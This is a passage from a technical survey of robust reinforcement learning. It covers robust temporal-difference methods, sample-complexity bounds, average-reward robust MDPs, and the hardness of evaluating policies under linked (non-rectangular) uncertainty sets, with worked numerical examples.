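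Robust TDC works for every discount factor and radius, but its guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary linear TD. The expected squared gradient falls as log T/√T after T steps, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the objective is flat. In the revenue example, exact gradient descent on the smoothed objective from θ = 0 ends near −11.6, whereas repeated projected updates from the same start reach 84. Each robust TDC update also sums over all states, which takes a lot of computation in the large problems that need approximation.

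Wang and Zou compared robust and ordinary TDC on Frozen Lake, a game on a 4 × 4 grid, with 30 runs of each. During training, the next state was random with probability 0.05 or 0.1, and δ was 0.1 or 0.2. They measured the squared gradient of the objective, which shrank faster and varied less between runs for robust TDC. Ordinary TDC could diverge when the probability was 0.1 and δ was 0.2. The gradient can be small even at a bad solution, so the experiment does not show how accurate the values were.

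### Evaluating one adversary at a time

In *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Policy Evaluation*, Li and Lan (2023) solve the adversary's control problem directly. Like the adversary's policy iteration described earlier, their algorithm alternates between evaluating the policy under a fixed kernel and changing that kernel to make it worse for the policy. It approximates values only in the evaluation step, which is a standard, linear problem.

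For the call centre with costs, ordinary TD under the nominal kernel gives value estimates of 91 and 182. The busy state looks worse, so the adversary makes the centre busy more often. If the learner can sample from this new kernel, TD uses the new chain's weights and converges to 24.5 and 49. The busy state still looks worse, so the adversary keeps this kernel and the procedure is stable. But the estimates are far from the true values of 135 and 138, because the single feature can't represent two nearly equal values. Adding a constant as a second feature would make the estimates exact.

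Li and Lan's adversary changes more gradually than this. At each state, it chooses the distribution that does the most damage according to a weighted sum of all past value estimates, with a penalty that discourages extreme choices. Using all the estimates makes the adversary less sensitive to noise in the latest one. Their uncertainty sets mix the nominal kernel with a share δ of distributions from a family that the analyst specifies.

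When the nominal kernel is known, the method converges geometrically, up to the approximation error of the standard evaluations. When it is unknown and there is one table entry per state, their bound on the number of samples has the leading term

Sδ² / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

At δ = 1 − γ, this equals the minimax rate for standard evaluation. Li and Lan conclude that robust evaluation needs no additional samples if the radius is at most of order 1 − γ. At δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the term is 100 times the standard rate, but it is only an upper bound. For full contamination sets, the earlier limit on the span suggests that robust evaluation actually needs fewer samples than standard evaluation.

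With linear approximation, evaluation needs on the order of δ²/ε² + log(1/ε) samples for accuracy in expectation and (δ² + 1)/ε² for accuracy with high probability. Accuracy in expectation still allows large errors in individual estimates. For example, if the true value is 135, an estimate that is 0 half the time and 270 the other half is correct in expectation.

### Continuous states with several simulators

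Li and colleagues extend the idea to continuous states, using the mixtures of K simulators described earlier. The learner can sample from the adversary's current kernel by picking a simulator with the probabilities the adversary has chosen, then drawing the next state from it. TD then evaluates the same kernel that generated its trajectories, so the mismatch in weights doesn't arise.

An adversary with a separate choice at every point of a continuous space would seem to need infinite memory. The algorithm calculates each choice only when a trajectory reaches the state. If H_i(s, k) is the estimated value of using simulator k at state s in round i, and the adversary may use any mixture, the probability of choosing k is proportional to

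exp( −Σᵢ αᵢ H_i(s, k) / λ )

where the αᵢ are step sizes and λ controls how quickly the adversary commits itself. Simulators that have led to low values become more likely. When the estimates are linear in the features, the learner only has to store a running sum of their weights.

The method estimates the robust value to within ε, with high probability, from about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic and other factors. The linear approximation adds further error. No method can improve on the dependence on ε, because the standard problem is a special case in which all the simulators are identical. Li and colleagues impose no limit on the discount factor or on how much the simulators differ. They also use the evaluation method inside a policy-learning algorithm that has the same dependence on ε and relies on the high-probability guarantee.

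In exchange, the learner needs samples from every simulator. If the kernels are generated by uncertain physical parameters, such as wind speed and direction, the analyst can sample K settings of those parameters. According to the paper, the error from using a finite K falls as 1/√K, with a factor that is polynomial in the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the state space.

### Choosing the set to suit the features

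Zhou and co-authors instead keep the projected update and change the uncertainty set in one of two ways, as described in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025). One construction uses several sampled next states for the same state and action, which requires a simulator. The other measures the distance between distributions by an integral probability metric, the largest difference between their expectations of any function in a chosen family.

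Suppose the family consists of weighted sums of the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. Ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on probabilities, the worst-case expectation is then

W(V_θ) = E₀[V_θ] − δ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. As with the norm balls described earlier, a single next state gives an unbiased target. The transition step now follows the nominal kernel, and its weights match the data. Only the penalty can still enlarge errors. If ‖θ‖ is at most c times the average error measure ‖V_θ‖, the update multiplies errors by at most γ(1 + cδ), which is below 1 when

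δ < (1 − γ) / (γc)

For c = 1, this condition allows a radius of about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Mandal and colleagues report a condition of this form for the integral metric, and Li and colleagues state that both of Zhou's constructions need sets with a diameter of order 1 − γ. The features determine which changes in the environment the set includes, so an analyst should check that these are the changes that matter. The main result is for control, and one version relies on a condition like the one from 2014.

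### Freezing the target

Mandal and colleagues use ordinary chi-square balls and data from a single trajectory. To avoid the one-sample bias from the square root in the dual formula, they rewrite the square root with a second variable u:

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }

For a fixed u, the right-hand side is linear in z, so an average over next states can replace z. The algorithm represents u and the usual dual variable as functions of the state and action, each with its own features, and updates both after every transition. Because u appears in a denominator, the algorithm keeps it above a small floor ℓ, which lowers the estimated worst-case expectation by at most ½√(1 + δ) ℓ.

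The algorithm works in blocks. In each block, it holds the old value function fixed, learns the two dual functions from N transitions, and uses K more transitions to fit new values to the resulting targets. Within a block, the learner solves ordinary regression problems with fixed targets. Across blocks, the proof compares each fitted update with the exact robust update, which is a γ-contraction in the largest error.

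The theorem covers every discount factor below 1, but its error bound includes the largest fitting error at any state and action, for any value function the algorithm might encounter. This error, divided by 1 − γ, remains in the bound however much data the learner collects. To make it zero, the features must represent the updates along the way as well as the correct values. The algorithm also cuts off estimates at the largest possible value. In the call centre with costs, a cutoff at 200 would stop the divergence, but the estimates would settle at 177 and 200 instead of 135 and 138.

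If the features are good enough for accuracy ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ transitions, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the error by a factor of ten would take a million times as much data. Most of this requirement comes from learning the dual functions, because the floor ℓ must shrink with ε and the gradients grow as ℓ shrinks. The experiments checked convergence against an exact solution on a small problem and also tested a neural network on a pendulum task, a case the theorem does not cover.

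*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) also fits the dual variable as a function of states and actions, for a learner that explores. It relies on a complexity measure called the robust Bellman-eluder dimension rather than on a contraction. This measure counts, roughly, how many times new data can reveal an error in the robust Bellman equation that did not show up in earlier data. If the count is small, the learner can find a good policy efficiently.

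### Evaluation guarantees and control guarantees

The methods answer different questions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Main requirement | Guarantee | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamar and colleagues | Any known rectangular set | γP ≤ βP̂ | Unique solution with bounded error | Evaluation |
| Wang and Zou | Contamination | A sum over all states per update | Approaches a stationary point | Evaluation |
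| Li and Lan | Nominal kernel mixed with a chosen family | Accurate standard evaluation under each kernel | About 1/ε² samples, plus approximation error | Evaluation |
| Zhou and co-authors | Built from features or repeated samples | Diameter of order 1 − γ | Finite-time bound for the learned policy | Control |
| Mandal and colleagues | Chi-square | Features that fit every robust update | About 1/ε⁶ samples, plus approximation error | Control |
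| Li and colleagues | Mixtures of K kernels | Samples from every kernel | About 1/ε² samples, plus approximation error | Both |

Mandal and colleagues' result should also hold for evaluation, because the robust operator is still a γ-contraction when the policy's average replaces the maximum over actions, and the rest of the argument needs little change. Extending the evaluation guarantees to control is harder. A method that alternates between evaluation and improvement will try policies that are poorly represented in the data, and an estimate that is accurate on average over the data can be badly wrong in the states those policies reach.

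## What changes when future reward is not discounted?

The reward per step in the long run is often a more natural measure than a discounted sum for systems that run indefinitely, such as queues, warehouses and communication networks. Under a kernel P, a policy's average reward is

g_P = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ]

and its robust average reward, g, is the lowest g_P in the uncertainty set. As in the discounted case, an adversary who can change the kernel at every step does no more damage than one who picks a single kernel for good.

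A machine that breaks permanently has an average reward of 0 for any survival probability below 1. If the machine can be repaired, its average reward depends on the failure and repair probabilities. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 per step while it is up, fails with probability 0.1 and, once down, is repaired with probability 0.2. It is up two thirds of the time, so its average reward is 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.667. With a TV radius of 0.1, the worst failure and repair probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, and the robust average reward is 0.333.

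These averages don't depend on whether the machine starts up or down. The relative value function h records what the start is worth, as the expected total of all future differences between the reward and its average:

h(s) = E[ (r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … | start in s ]

It replaces V in the robust Bellman equation:

h(s) + g = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + W(h) ]

Xu and colleagues use a 2023 result that any solution of this equation gives the robust average reward g and the relative value function under a worst-case kernel. For the machine, h(up) − h(down) is 1 divided by the sum of the failure and repair probabilities, or 3.33. The robust gap is also 3.33, because the adversary raises the failure probability by the same amount that it lowers the repair probability. The minimum in the definition applies only to the average reward. The set also includes a machine that never fails and has a repair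 probability of 0.1. Its gap is 10, but it is not the worst case because its average reward is 1.

### What is lost with the discount factor

If h solves the equation, so does h plus any constant, since the constant appears on both sides. For the same reason, the update is not a contraction in any norm. Adding 5 to every entry of a value function adds 5 to every entry of its update, so the original and shifted functions are as far apart after the update as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, the difference of 5 in each entry would shrink to 4.5.

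Repeated updates of the machine's values therefore never settle. If they start from zero and g is not subtracted, the values eventually grow by about 0.333 per round. The gap between the two states' values does settle, rising through 1, 1.7 and 2.19 toward 3.33. This suggests measuring errors by their span, which stays the same when a constant is added to every value. The span is a semi-norm, which is like a norm except that it can be zero for nonzero vectors.

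The discount factor also made the distant future unimportant. Without it, two starting states can have different long-run average rewards if the chain never connects them. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that, under every kernel in the set, the policy's chain can reach every state from every other (irreducibility) and has no fixed cycle length (aperiodicity). Together, these conditions make the effect of a finite chain's starting state fade over time. For the repairable machine, the assumption requires a TV radius below 0.1, because at 0.1 the set includes a machine that never fails and so never reaches the down state.

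### From convergence to a sample size

Wang, Velasquez and colleagues proposed a model-free evaluation method in 2023 and proved that it converges with probability 1. Their proof treats the updates as a noisy version of a differential equation. It shows what the estimates converge to but not how many samples they need to get close.

Xu and colleagues gave the first such sample size in 2025. Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, it estimates W(V) at every state and action. For a contamination set it uses one sampled next state, and for TV and Wasserstein sets it uses the truncated multilevel estimator. It then moves V a small step towards the updated values and subtracts the value of a fixed anchor state from every entry. It can leave g at zero in this phase, because a wrong g only shifts every value by the same constant.

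The second phase holds V fixed and estimates the average over states of

Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + W(V) ] − V(s)

If V is correct, this quantity equals g at every state. For the machine, it is 1 + 0.8 × 3.33 − 3.33 = 0.333 in the up state and 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.333 in the down state.

For both h and g, the number of samples is of order

SA t_mix² / ((1 − κ)² ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the factor by which one exact update shrinks errors. No estimator can improve on the dependence on ε, since estimating even a single unknown probability takes about 1/ε² samples. The bound is only useful, however, if κ is below 1.

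### Does one update shrink the span?

An early version of the paper claims that it does for every irreducible and aperiodic chain, and that a robust update inherits this property. A machine with a repair shop is a counterexample. A working machine keeps working with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1. A broken machine always goes to the shop, and a machine in the shop always returns to work. This chain is irreducible, and it is aperiodic because a working machine can remain in the working state.

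"Working" and "broken" have no possible next state in common. If the errors are 1 for working, 1 for broken and 0 for the shop, they become 1, 0 and 1 after one update, so the span is still 1. After a second update, they are 0.9, 1 and 1, and the span is 0.1.

The last step of the proof is wrong. For some number m, m updates together shrink every span by a fixed factor, but the proof takes the m-th root of that factor as the factor for each single update. In the example, two updates always multiply the span by at most 0.19, whose square root is about 0.44, but the first update can leave the span unchanged.

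### A positive radius can bring back the contraction

For contamination and TV sets with the same radius everywhere, the claim is true for a simpler reason. The TV formula given earlier can be rewritten as

W(V) = δ min V + (1 − δ) T(V)

where T(V) is the average of V over the worst share 1 − δ of nominal outcomes. The first term is the same at every state, so it drops out of the span. If the errors in V lie between two numbers, so do the errors in T(V), and each update therefore multiplies the span of the error by at most 1 − δ. For contamination sets, the ordinary nominal expectation replaces T(V) and the argument is the same. Neither case needs any assumption about how the nominal chain mixes.

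In effect, the adversary restores a discount factor of 1 − δ. For contamination sets, this gives an exact formula. Let V be the policy's standard discounted value function at γ = 1 − δ. Then

g = δ min V

and h is V up to a constant. For the repairable machine with δ = 0.1, the standard discounted value of the down state at γ = 0.9 is 4.86, so the robust average reward is 0.486. Direct calculation confirms this, since contamination changes the failure probability to 0.19 and the repair probability to 0.18, and 0.18/0.37 = 0.486.

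A learner can therefore estimate this robust average reward by ordinary discounted evaluation. To estimate g to within ε, it only needs to estimate V to within ε/δ. At the minimax rate for standard evaluation, this takes about S/(δε²) samples, a bound that does not depend on the mixing time.

With a Wasserstein ball, there may be no state that receives extra probability from every state, because the adversary may move probability to a fairly bad state nearby rather than to the worst state far away. The same difficulty arises for a TV ball whose radius is zero at some states.

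### A semi-norm built for the set

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe the contraction in Xu and colleagues' published paper as holding for a specially defined semi-norm, not the span. One way to build such a semi-norm is to count not only an error's present span but also the spans it could have after later updates:

N(x) = max over k and P₁, …, P_k of span(P_k ⋯ P₁ x) / βᵏ

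Here β is below 1, the kernels come from the uncertainty set, and k can be any number of updates, including zero. Applying P to x is one of the updates already included in N(x), so N(Px) ≤ βN(x).

For the machine with a repair shop and β = 0.5, N(x) is the larger of span(x) and twice span(Px). The error that caused trouble has a span of 1 before and after the first update, so N starts at 2. After that update, the span is still 1, but a second update would reduce it to 0.1, so N falls to 1.

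The argument also applies to robust updates when the set is convex, as all the balls here are. The difference between W(U) and W(V) lies between the expected values of U − V under the two minimising distributions. Some mixture of these distributions gives exactly that difference, so the robust updates of U and V differ by P(U − V) for some kernel P in the set. But P can change from one update to the next, so N is finite only if the chain also mixes when the adversary switches kernels.

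Mixing under each fixed kernel does not guarantee a common semi-norm. Suppose a circular route has a random delay of zero or one step, followed by a fork where one branch takes one step longer than the other. If the branch is fixed, the delays accumulate and the traveller's position eventually no longer depends on the starting point. An adversary who alternates between the branches can send early arrivals the long way and late arrivals the short way. Every lap then takes the same time, and two travellers who start at different points may never meet. Every fixed kernel in such an example can be made irreducible and aperiodic, so a common semi-norm needs a stronger assumption than the one Xu and colleagues state.

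A method that improves the policy also needs one contraction factor that holds for every policy it might try. For TV balls with a common radius, the factor 1 − δ does. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal give bounds for Q-learning and for actor-critic methods, which alternate between evaluating a policy and adjusting it. Lu and colleagues list their rate as S²A²/ε² for TV and Wasserstein sets. The constant omitted from this rate must depend on the radius or on mixing, because the problem becomes the standard one as the radius shrinks, and the standard rate grows without limit for chains that mix slowly.

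### The price of robustness for learning a policy

Let H₀ be the span of the relative value function for the best policy in the nominal environment, and H the span for the best robust policy. Both count as at least 1. In the standard problem, finding a policy within ε of the best average reward takes about SA·H₀/ε² samples from a generative model. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, from August 2026, proves upper and lower bounds for TV sets that match up to logarithmic factors:

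- if ε is at least of order δH₀, the total is SA min{H₀, H} / ε²
- if ε is smaller, the total is SA (min{H₀, H} + δH²) / ε²

Here δ is the largest radius in the set, and individual state-action pairs may have smaller radii. The paper lists earlier upper bounds of order SA/ε² times the square of a robust span that is at least H.

Some policy that is optimal in the nominal environment loses at most δH₀ of average reward in the worst case, because moving a share δ of probability changes the expected next relative value by at most δH₀. If that loss is acceptable, the learner can solve the standard problem and ignore the uncertainty set. The bound is tight for the repairable machine, whose robust average reward is 0.667 − 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.333.

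A rough variance calculation explains the extra term for smaller ε. Under the worst-case kernel, the variance of the next relative value averages about H per step, by the same reasoning that gave D in the discounted case. But the samples come from the nominal kernel, which can differ from the worst-case kernel by a share δ of the probability. That difference can change the variance by about δH², so the variance in the data can be higher by that amount.

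The method behind the upper bound solves a discounted problem with γ close to 1. When the span is known, the robust version sets 1 − γ = ε/(3H). For a fixed policy, (1 − γ)V differs from g by at most 1 − γ times the span of h. At γ = 0.99, the repairable machine's robust values are 35.5 and 32.2. Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives 0.355 and 0.322, both within 0.033 of the correct 0.333. With the method's choice of γ, a general discounted bound would give SA·H/ε³ samples. The sharper rate comes from using the limited span of the values throughout the proof.

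A second version of the method doesn't require knowing either span. It computes a standard and a robust candidate policy for each of the discount factors 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. It then evaluates every candidate in the estimated robust problem, subtracts an allowance for sampling error to get a lower bound, and returns the policy with the highest bound. The choice of policy therefore depends on robust policy evaluation. In simulations, the method moved from choosing standard candidates to choosing robust ones as δH₀/ε rose from 0.2 to 2. At both ends of that range, it chose an effective horizon within a factor of two of the theory's recommendation.

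### The extra term needs unequal radii

When all the TV sets have the same radius, the earlier bound on the span of discounted values becomes 1/δ as γ approaches 1, so H ≤ 1/δ and therefore δH² ≤ H. Lu and colleagues prove the same bound on H and show that some two-state examples reach it.

This does not fully settle the question, because the first term in the rate is the smaller of H₀ and H, and H might be much larger than H₀. A short argument rules this out when the radius is the same everywhere. Let V be the best standard values at a discount factor of 1 − δ. By a lemma in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, the span of V is at most 2H₀. Up to a constant, the robust relative values solve the same discounted problem, with the average T over the worst outcomes replacing the ordinary expectation. This lowers each expected value by at most δ times the span of V, so the total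 reduction over an effective horizon of 1/δ steps is at most the span of V. The span of the robust values is therefore at most twice the span of V, so H ≤ 4H₀.

Together, the two limits imply that δH² is at most four times min{H₀, H}. With a common radius, the extra term therefore changes the rate by at most a constant factor. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the robust problem never requires more samples than the standard one, and it requires fewer when H₀ is well above 1/δ. This agrees with the discounted result for TV sets.

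An analyst who trusts some parts of a model more than others can reasonably choose unequal radii. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.01 and is repaired with probability 0.11. The next table shows how many samples per state give a standard error of ε in its average reward, calculated with the delta method. Each entry in the last column should be divided by ε².

| Radius while up | Radius while down | Average reward | Span of h | Samples per state |
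| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.917 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 50 | 67 |

In the last row, the analyst trusts the failure rate completely but not the repair rate. The worst machine then fails rarely and stays down for 100 steps on average, so a small error in the repair probability has a large effect. Letting the failure probability vary too enlarges the uncertainty set but makes estimation easier, because the worst machine fails so often that being up is worth much less.

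The second row takes about nine times as many samples as the first, even though the radius is uniform, because standard evaluation is easy on this particular machine. The minimax rates are for policy learning and the table is for a fixed policy, but the table shows the same sensitivity to unequal radii.

### Chains that mix only under some policies

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* assumes that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the chain ends up in a single group of connected states. In September 2026, Lu and colleagues replaced this assumption with conditions based on weak communication, which still allows for a bad policy that can get stuck in some of the states. An MDP is weakly communicating if its states can be split into a group where some policy leads from any state to any other and a group that the process eventually leaves under every policy.

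For KL and chi-square sets, the results require the nominal MDP to be weakly communicating and the radius δ to be small enough that the adversary can't reduce the probability of any possible transition to zero. With KL balls chosen separately for each state-action pair, this means δ < log(1/(1 − p_min)), or about 0.105 when p_min is 0.1. For TV and Wasserstein sets, any positive radius is enough, and the nominal MDP need not be weakly communicating, because the adversary can always connect the states. The results also cover s-rectangular sets.

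Their algorithm draws n samples per state-action pair and solves the estimated robust problem at γ = 1 − 1/√n, so it doesn't need to know the span. The numbers of samples it needs are of order

SA·H² / (p_min ε²) to estimate the best robust average reward, and SA·H² / (p_min² ε²) to find a policy that comes within ε of it

For TV sets, this bound is looser than H + δH², but it holds under weaker conditions and for more kinds of set. In experiments on a three-state problem with up to 100,000 samples per pair, the estimation error fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√n for all eight combinations of set and rectangularity.

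The span H can be very large for KL and chi-square sets. For small radii, Lu and colleagues bound it above by roughly (2/p_min)^(S−1) and construct problems where it is at least about (1/p_min)^(S−1), which is a billion with 10 states and p_min = 0.1. The span in these problems is this large even when the radius is arbitrarily small, so its size comes almost entirely from how slowly the nominal chain connects its states rather than from the adversary.

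Weak communication is a condition for policy learning, but it isn't enough for evaluating a fixed policy. In the three-state test problem, a policy that always takes the first action stays forever in whichever of two states it reaches first. If those states had different rewards, the policy's average reward would depend on where it started. A KL adversary cannot connect the two states, but a TV adversary with the same positive radius everywhere can, so under TV the fixed policy has a single robust average reward.

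## What if the worst cases at different states are linked?

Letting the adversary choose separately at each state is unrealistic when one unknown cause, such as wear, affects many transitions at once. The rectangular worst case may then combine transitions that cannot occur together.

Suppose two used machines took turns doing the same job. Their owner knows the total wear but not how it was divided. Machine A now survives each step with probability 0.9 − w and machine B with probability 0.9 + w, for some unknown w between −0.1 and 0.1. An engineer will receive one of them, each with probability 0.5. The delivery has zero reward, and γ = 0.9.

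| Wear | Value of A | Value of B | Value at delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w = −0.1 | 10 | 3.57 | 6.11 |
| w = 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| w = 0.1 | 3.57 | 10 | 6.11 |
| Chosen separately for A and B | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.21 |

The linked worst case at delivery is 4.74, the same as the nominal value, because any wear taken off one machine goes onto the other. The rectangular worst case is a third lower, but it requires both machines to have had the larger share of the wear.

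Linking matters here only because each machine has a different worst value of w. If a larger w made both machines less reliable, the adversary would choose the largest w for both, and the rectangular answer would be correct.

There is also a statistical reason to link states. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that the smallest confidence regions for a kernel are, in large samples, ellipsoids that tie the states together. If ten survival probabilities are estimated independently with equal standard errors, a 95% ellipsoid allows one estimate to be off by 4.3 standard errors, but only 1.35 each if all ten are off by the same amount. A rectangular 95% region has to allow all ten to be off by 2.8 standard errors in the bad direction at once, which is extremely unlikely.

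### The step that fails

For a linked set, the solution of V = B(V) is still a lower bound on the policy's value under every kernel in the set. But the bound may not be attained, because the minimising distributions at different states might not together form a kernel in the set. In the example, that kernel would need w = 0.1 for A and w = −0.1 for B.

The Bellman equation fails at the delivery state. The linked worst-case values are 3.57 starting with A, 3.57 starting with B and 4.74 starting at delivery. The transition probabilities out of the delivery state are known, so the Bellman equation would make its value 0.9 times the average of the values for A and B, or 3.21. The equation fails because each 3.57 comes from a different w.

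The operator B is still a contraction, so repeated updates converge as usual, but to the value for the rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains the linked one. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular ones make the robust Bellman equation for the best policy correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. A linked set may still give the right answer for particular rewards, as when wear harms both machines.

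If the adversary could choose w again after seeing which machine arrived, the value at delivery would also fall to 3.21. So whether the adversary must pick one kernel for all time matters for linked sets, though it did not for rectangular ones. An analyst should link the states only if the unknown cause stays fixed.

### Evaluation becomes NP-hard

With a single unknown parameter, the analyst can try a fine grid of values and solve the ordinary Bellman equation, a linear system, for each. With 25 parameters and ten values each, that would mean solving 10²⁵ linear systems. Standard evaluation with a known kernel solves only one, which takes about S³ operations by elimination.

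A theorem by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), which Li and colleagues restate, makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. Deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard for non-rectangular sets, even if the set is a convex polyhedron. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, including many for which nobody has found one. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in its description are small.

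Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of n cities exactly once. The states are the cities, and there is only one action. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities out of each city add up to 1, as do the probabilities into each city. This last condition links the states. The traveller starts at home and collects a reward of 1 on every visit there, so the adversary lowers the value by delaying each return.

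The second condition limits the average return time to n steps. For a given average, discounting makes the total reward lowest when every return takes the same time. The value is therefore at least

1 / (1 − γⁿ)

and it equals this only if the traveller always returns after exactly n steps, which is possible only if the round trip exists. For ten cities and γ = 0.9, the worst-case value is 1.535 if there is such a trip and higher if there isn't. Evaluating the one available policy exactly would settle the question. Without the second condition, the set would be rectangular and the adversary's problem an ordinary MDP.

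Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every polyhedron, but many particular sets remain easy. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the whole set, so the difficulty is computational and more data would not remove it.

The amount of data needed can stay moderate. Suppose the linked set consists of the nominal kernel plus perturbations from a known set, and that adding them to the estimated kernel also gives valid kernels. For each perturbation, the error in the policy's value is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in an expected next-state value. The error in the minimum over all perturbations is at most the largest of these value errors. With rewards between 0 and 1, a crude calculation gives a total of about S²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. Even with enough data to determine the robust value, a learner could still have no practical way to compute it.

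### Searching for the worst kernel

Without a Bellman equation, the natural approach is to start from some kernel, change it to make the policy do worse, and repeat. This search can stop before it reaches the worst kernel. Suppose a job earns a reward of 1 if it gets through two machines. It gets through the first with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.3 and 0.8. Ignoring discounting, the value is x(1 − x). A search that starts at x = 0.4 and takes small steps that each lower the value ends at x = 0.3, where the value is 0.21. The true worst case is 0.16, at x = 0.8.

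Li and colleagues propose two methods. The first, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise so that the search can escape from places like x = 0.3. It describes the kernel by q parameters. At each iteration, it calculates how the policy's value changes with each parameter, moves them in the harmful direction, adds Gaussian noise, and returns to the nearest point in the set if it has left it. With little noise and enough iterations, the final kernel is on average within ε of the worst case. The guarantee requires a number of iterations of order

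exp(c qᵇ) / εᵃ

for constants c > 0, a > 4 and b > 1. It is therefore polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of parameters, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem.

The second method, conservative policy iteration, is deterministic. It approximates the value by a linear function of the kernel, finds the kernel in the set that is worst for this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops when the approximation promises an improvement of no more than ε for the adversary. With costs between 0 and 1, this takes at most 8γ²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵) iterations, whatever the number of parameters. The distance from the true worst case is then at most

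D (2ε + N)

Here D is the largest ratio between the discounted times that two kernels in the rectangular hull spend in the same state. N measures how far the set is from rectangular, and is defined as how much more harm the linear approximation allows in the hull than in the set itself. For a rectangular set, N is zero and the method finds the worst case to any accuracy. Otherwise, the term DN remains however long the method runs. The theorem also requires that every state can be reached from every other under all kernels in the hull.

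A search that misses the worst kernel overestimates the policy's worst-case value, because the kernel it finds gives a higher value. The rectangular hull underestimates the worst-case value. For the job, the hull gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the kernel at x = 0.3 gives 0.21, so the worst-case value is between these two numbers.

### How the two methods performed

Li and colleagues first evaluated a policy that moves at random on a 5 × 5 grid. With a rectangular set, the two methods' results matched. With small ellipsoidal sets, the Langevin method found kernels with higher costs, so the deterministic method's result was not the worst case. On 2 × 2 grids, the Langevin result was up to 80% higher than the deterministic one. The results matched again for large ellipsoids, which contain almost every possible kernel and are therefore nearly rectangular.

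The Langevin method was also faster on the ellipsoidal sets, taking about 310 to 430 seconds compared with 500 to 1,950 for the method with the better theoretical rate. It ran for only 100 iterations on a kernel with 2,400 parameters, far fewer than its guarantee requires. The higher costs are still valid evidence against the deterministic method because actual kernels in the set produce them, but nobody knows whether worse kernels exist.

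In a second experiment, the researchers learned policies for a machine-replacement problem with ten states and 25 unknown parameters. They built ellipsoidal confidence regions from observed histories and used the Langevin method to evaluate each candidate policy. The lowest possible cost under the true kernel was 5.98. With 500 observations, their policies cost between 6.5 and 8.4, depending on the confidence level, while policies from an approximate 2013 method cost between 13 and 19. They also cite earlier results in which policies based on s-rectangular hulls cost up to 30% more than those from the 2013 method, and policies based on (s, a)-rectangular hulls cost up to 60% more.

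### Linked sets that remain tractable

In some linked sets, a single kernel is worst for every state. The shared-factor sets in *Robust Markov Decision Process* are an example. Each row of the kernel is a known mixture of r uncertain distributions, called factors, so changing one factor changes many rows. But the worst choice for each factor is the distribution with the lowest expected next-state value, whichever row uses it. The same choice of factors is therefore worst for every state, and Grand-Clément shows that the policy's worst-case value is the same as for the (s, a)-rectangular hull.

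This requires rewards that do not depend on the next state. If they do, making an outcome more likely under a factor may lower the value at one state and raise it at another. Grand-Clément proves that evaluation is then NP-hard even with a single factor, and credits ChatGPT with finding the proof. In the proof, the states are people, and every step draws the next person from the same unknown distribution. A step has reward 1 unless two different people who know each other follow one another, in which case it has reward 0. The adversary does best by drawing with equal probability from the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. If that group has k members, the average reward per step is 1/k, so computing the value also gives the group's size, which is NP-hard to find.

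Another kind of set limits how many times the adversary may depart from the nominal kernel along a trajectory. Adding the number of remaining departures to the state makes the Bellman equation work again. For the original machine, suppose each departure lowers the survival probability from 0.9 to 0.8 for one step. If V_k is the value with k departures left, the adversary does best to use them immediately, and

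V_k = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V_{k−1}

The value falls from 5.26 with no departures to 4.79 with one, 4.45 with two and 4.20 with three, approaching the rectangular value of 3.57. According to Grand-Clément, a major limitation of these models is that the decision maker has to observe the adversary's past choices. This is a problem when choosing a policy, but not when evaluating one that ignores those choices.

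An analyst can also put a single limit on the total change across all states. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the general NP-hardness result does not apply to sets bounded in an Lp norm. Such a set is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the limit among the states. For example, if the adversary can lower the survival probabilities of the two used machines by a total of 0.1, the worst division is 0.05 each, which gives a value of 3.83 at delivery. Computing the worst-case value may still be slow, because it requires finding the worst division.

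### Linked sets and average reward

Worst cases at different states can also conflict when the measure is long-run average reward. Take the repairable machine that fails with probability 0.1 and is repaired with probability 0.2, and suppose that a design change of unknown size u raises or lowers both probabilities by the same amount, up to 0.1. Its average reward is

(0.2 + u) / (0.3 + 2u)

which is lowest at u = 0.1, where it is 0.6, compared with the rectangular worst case of 0.333.

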